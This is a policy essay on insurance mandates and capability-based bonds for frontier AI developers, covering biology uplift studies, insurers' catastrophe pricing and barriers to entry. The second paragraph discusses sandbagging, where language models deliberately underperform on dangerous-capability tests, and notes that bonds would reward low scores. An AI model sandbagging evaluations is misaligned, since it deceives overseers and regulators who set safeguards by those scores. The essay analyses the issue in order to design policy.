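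Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. One reason is that tests become saturated: once models get nearly every task right, a test can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have reached that point. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. An insurer that gave the company a discount for those classifiers would have missed the gap too.

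Language models can also underperform selectively on tests for dangerous capabilities, as van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). The paper isn't evidence that commercial models do this unprompted, but a capability-based bond would give developers a reason to welcome a low score. In the illustrative scheme above, moving a model from tier 3 to tier 2 would save its developer $495 million a year. Officials would need to run their own tests, and to train the model further on the test tasks to see whether its score jumps.

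### Test scores and results in the laboratory

In biology, performance on tests can be compared directly with performance in the real world. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

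*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models without the usual safety classifiers, while the others had only the internet. The five tasks were modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and professional forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

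The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also got further through almost every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35.

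The two studies used models from the same generation, but an official would set very different prices depending on which study they used. Suppose novices have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected cost of $100 million a year, and that a model multiplies this chance by the effect each study measured. The model would add $316 million a year to the expected cost on Zhang and colleagues' figure and $32 million on Hong and colleagues' central estimate, whose range runs from a reduction of $31 million to an increase of $135 million. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks, but an official who relied on the computer-based tests would charge about ten times as much as one who used Hong and colleagues' central estimate.

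The laboratory result may not last. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. The advice had become more accurate by 2026, and developers can fix bad advice much more easily than they can teach manual skill. Hong and colleagues also tested only novices. Experienced biologists can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they might gain more.

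### What a tenfold error does to a premium or a bond

If a $2 billion policy has a 0.1% chance of paying out in full, the fair premium is $2 million. At 1%, it is $20 million. Misjudging the risk therefore changes the premium, and it also changes how the developer behaves. In the table, the firm again has $1 billion in assets, could cause $100 billion of harm, and has to buy $2 billion of cover. The insurer can see the firm's precautions and adjusts the premium to match, but misjudges the overall level of risk.

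| Insurer's estimate of the risk | Premium | Spending on care | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true figure | $17 million | $18 million | 8.3% |
| Correct | $67 million | $110 million | 3.3% |
| Ten times the true figure | $95 million | $304 million | 0.5% |

Underpricing removes most of the benefit of compulsory insurance, since the risk without any cover was 10%. Overpricing makes the firm safer in this example, because $2 billion of cover is only 2% of the harm and the higher premium makes up for some of the uninsured harm. It would also raise the cost of care and insurance to about $400 million, so a firm that expected to earn $300 million from the model would abandon it. That would be the right decision here, but the wrong one for a model with large benefits or little danger.

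How much an error in the estimated probability changes a bond depends on the bond's formula. If officials set the bond at the expected loss, a tenfold error changes it tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion for a $100 billion disaster. Perrings's bond, based on the worst believable loss, would not change, although officials could be just as wrong about what is believable. The method for rocket launches is the most vulnerable to such errors, because it counts only losses with at least a one in ten million chance. Officials who put the chance at one in 20 million when it was one in two million would leave the loss out completely.

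Fixed tiers create a similar jump. In the illustrative scheme, a slightly higher score could raise the bond from $500 million to $5 billion. With a sliding scale between tiers, a small measurement error would change the bond by much less.

Revenue can distort fines even more than these large errors would. Alibaba's maximum European fine is about 250 times MiniMax's, a far larger distortion than a tenfold error in measuring capability. But a company can predict its maximum fine from revenue, and a court can check it. That may well matter more than a closer link to danger for a duty such as publishing a safety framework, where a fine only has to exceed what the company saves by not complying.

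### How insurers have priced catastrophes

Trout uses the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums, to examine whether insurers have priced rare disasters correctly. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40 to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

Cyber insurers have done better than their critics imply. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. Ratios and premiums later returned to normal. These figures show that insurers charged enough in total, but not that they could tell careful customers from careless ones, and a developer's incentives depend on that ability.

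Life insurers had long included epidemics in their models and came through the pandemic fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for interrupted trade had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many of them thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

Nearly everyone underestimated the risk of terrorism. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically covered it in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

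Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. By 1992, the accident record had shown that the insurers' estimate was closer. For a policy that paid $500 million after each such accident, the fair annual premium would be $1.25 million under the insurers' estimate and $25,000 under the government's. The comparison may overstate the insurers' skill, since the government study dates from 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the premium study came after it.

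Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they recognise it, even with little data, but fail when they never thought of it. AI developers and governments have already named several dangers, such as biological weapons and escaped models, so insurers at least know what to look for. But where insurers priced dangers well, their policies had limits and exclusions that protected them from the largest losses. After inflation, the main nuclear insurer offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

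The prices suggested for AI insurance show how unsure insurers are of the risk. A developer with a 0.1% chance of a disaster should pay about 0.1% of the policy limit, plus the insurer's costs. The 6 to 10% that specialist insurers might charge is 60 to 100 times as much. That price might be fair for a reckless developer, but careful developers would pay it too.

Competition could instead make premiums too low. If three insurers put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, the developer will buy from the most optimistic one. Trout notes that insurers add a charge for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from this "winner's curse". A single mutual would avoid the problem, but no rival could undercut it if it charged too much.

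### Findings that would strengthen capability-based pricing

A few years without a disaster would be very weak evidence that the risk is low. If five frontier laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 95%. If each had a 1% chance, it would still be 61%, so a decade without a disaster would only slightly favour the lower estimate.

Counting near misses would settle the matter sooner. If serious escapes and thefts were 20 times as common as disasters, the five laboratories together would have about one near miss every ten years at the lower risk and ten at the higher. An insurer could also publish its safety ratings in advance. Trout reports that nuclear insurers' ratings of reactors correlate with government inspectors' findings. If ratings of AI laboratories predicted which ones later had near misses, that would be good evidence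 that premiums could reward care. If they didn't, a flat deposit for every developer above a compute threshold would be easier to defend.

A larger laboratory trial with current models would also help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of Hong and colleagues' 6.6% completion rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as that study had. If several trials showed that test scores predicted what people could do in the laboratory, officials could use those scores to set the size of bonds with some confidence. If a trial with experienced biologists and better models also produced a null result, officials should considerably lower the biological part of a bond.

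### What cover costs a new laboratory

At the prices above, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, about as much as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Compulsory insurance would therefore about double the cost of a newcomer's first frontier-scale run. OpenAI's costs would rise by at most 0.4%, since it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year.

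The seven-person start-ups that a16z wants to protect do not train models of this size, so a mandate with a compute threshold would not apply to them. The burden would fall on well-funded newcomers. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop would spend 10 to 17% of the money it has raised on its first year's premium.

A $2 billion policy at these prices would have increased OpenAI's expected 2022 loss by 22 to 37%. Its investors might have covered the cost. If they had refused, the mandate could have held back a company that now competes with Google at the frontier, while the cost to Google would have been negligible.

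Other industries show that such rules can push firms out or help new ones enter. When Texas required bonds from oil and gas producers, many of the smallest left and the largest were barely affected. According to Trout, utilities largely refused to build commercial nuclear reactors until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act required insurance but also capped liability and provided government cover for losses above the insured amount. That was a large subsidy, so the industry's later growth isn't evidence that an insurance mandate alone attracts new firms.

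### When a firm should stay out

Supporters of compulsory cover reply that a firm should not take on a hazard it can't cover. The argument is persuasive when the project costs society more than it is worth, as in the earlier example of a model that would earn $300 million but cost at least $561 million in care and expected harm.

The argument is less persuasive when other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a model would be worth $1 billion to society and cost the same $561 million. A developer that could collect only half the benefit from customers would earn $500 million, so it would abandon the project, even though going ahead would have left society $439 million better off. Open-weight developers are especially likely to be in this position. A grant is the better answer in such cases, because letting the firm go without cover would also remove its reason to be careful.

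New competitors also lower prices. Anthropic's third-quarter sales equal about $68 billion a year, so a rival that forced it to cut prices by 3% would save its customers about $2 billion. A careful entrant with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would add only $100 million in expected harm, but one with a 2% chance would add $2 billion, cancelling the whole saving. Most of that saving is also money Anthropic would otherwise have kept. Competition is therefore a strong reason to make cover affordable for careful entrants, but it does little to justify exempting careless ones.

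More competitors can also make companies rush for fear of falling behind. Trout adds that the industry may tend towards monopoly whatever the law does, which would make new barriers matter less. That prediction looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because three companies are close together at the top of the rankings and investors have put billions of dollars into newcomers.

### Cheaper ways in

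Lawmakers could require less cover for less dangerous models, so a newcomer with a modest model would pay little until it caught up with the frontier. Trout suggests that smaller developers' cover could instead scale with their activity, which would be easier to measure. However, measuring activity by sales would bring back the original problem, because Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales, would need no cover.

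A mutual could lower the price for everyone, but its largest members would have a motive to keep rivals out, for example by demanding a high joining fee. The law should require the mutual to admit any developer that meets published safety standards, and to keep its inspectors' findings about each member confidential from the others.

It should also stop the largest companies from leaving the pool. Suppose a specialist insurer spends $200 million a year on engineers and inspections. If eight developers shared that cost equally, each would pay $25 million. If five of them insured themselves through their own subsidiaries, the other three would each pay about $67 million. Trout would ban such arrangements partly for this reason.

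The government could also provide part of the cover. A newcomer might buy $500 million from private insurers and the other $1.5 billion from the state. Private insurers charging 6 to 10% of the amount covered would want $90 million to $150 million a year for the state's portion. If the chance of a full payout is 0.5%, the fair price is only $7.5 million, so the government could charge several times that and still save the newcomer a lot of money. But if the true chance is 5%, the fair price is $75 million, and a government that charged $7.5 million would be giving a risky laboratory $67.5 million a year of taxpayers' money. The government should therefore charge much more to developers that inspectors rate poorly.

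Public cover would matter most after a disaster. If AI insurance prices then rose as terrorism insurance prices did at O'Hare, an insurance mandate would shut out careful newcomers because of an accident they didn't cause. A law could keep the public layer available at a fixed price for a year or two while private insurers reassessed the risk.

Before passing a mandate, lawmakers could test its effect on entry by asking insurers to quote for two hypothetical laboratories with identical models and safety practices, one with $1 billion in cash and the other with $50 billion. If the poorer laboratory could get cover only at a much higher price, or not at all, both the objection about competition and the case for a public layer would be strong. If the quotes were similar, and the firms that later dropped out were mostly those with poor inspection results, opponents of the mandate would have a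 much weaker case.
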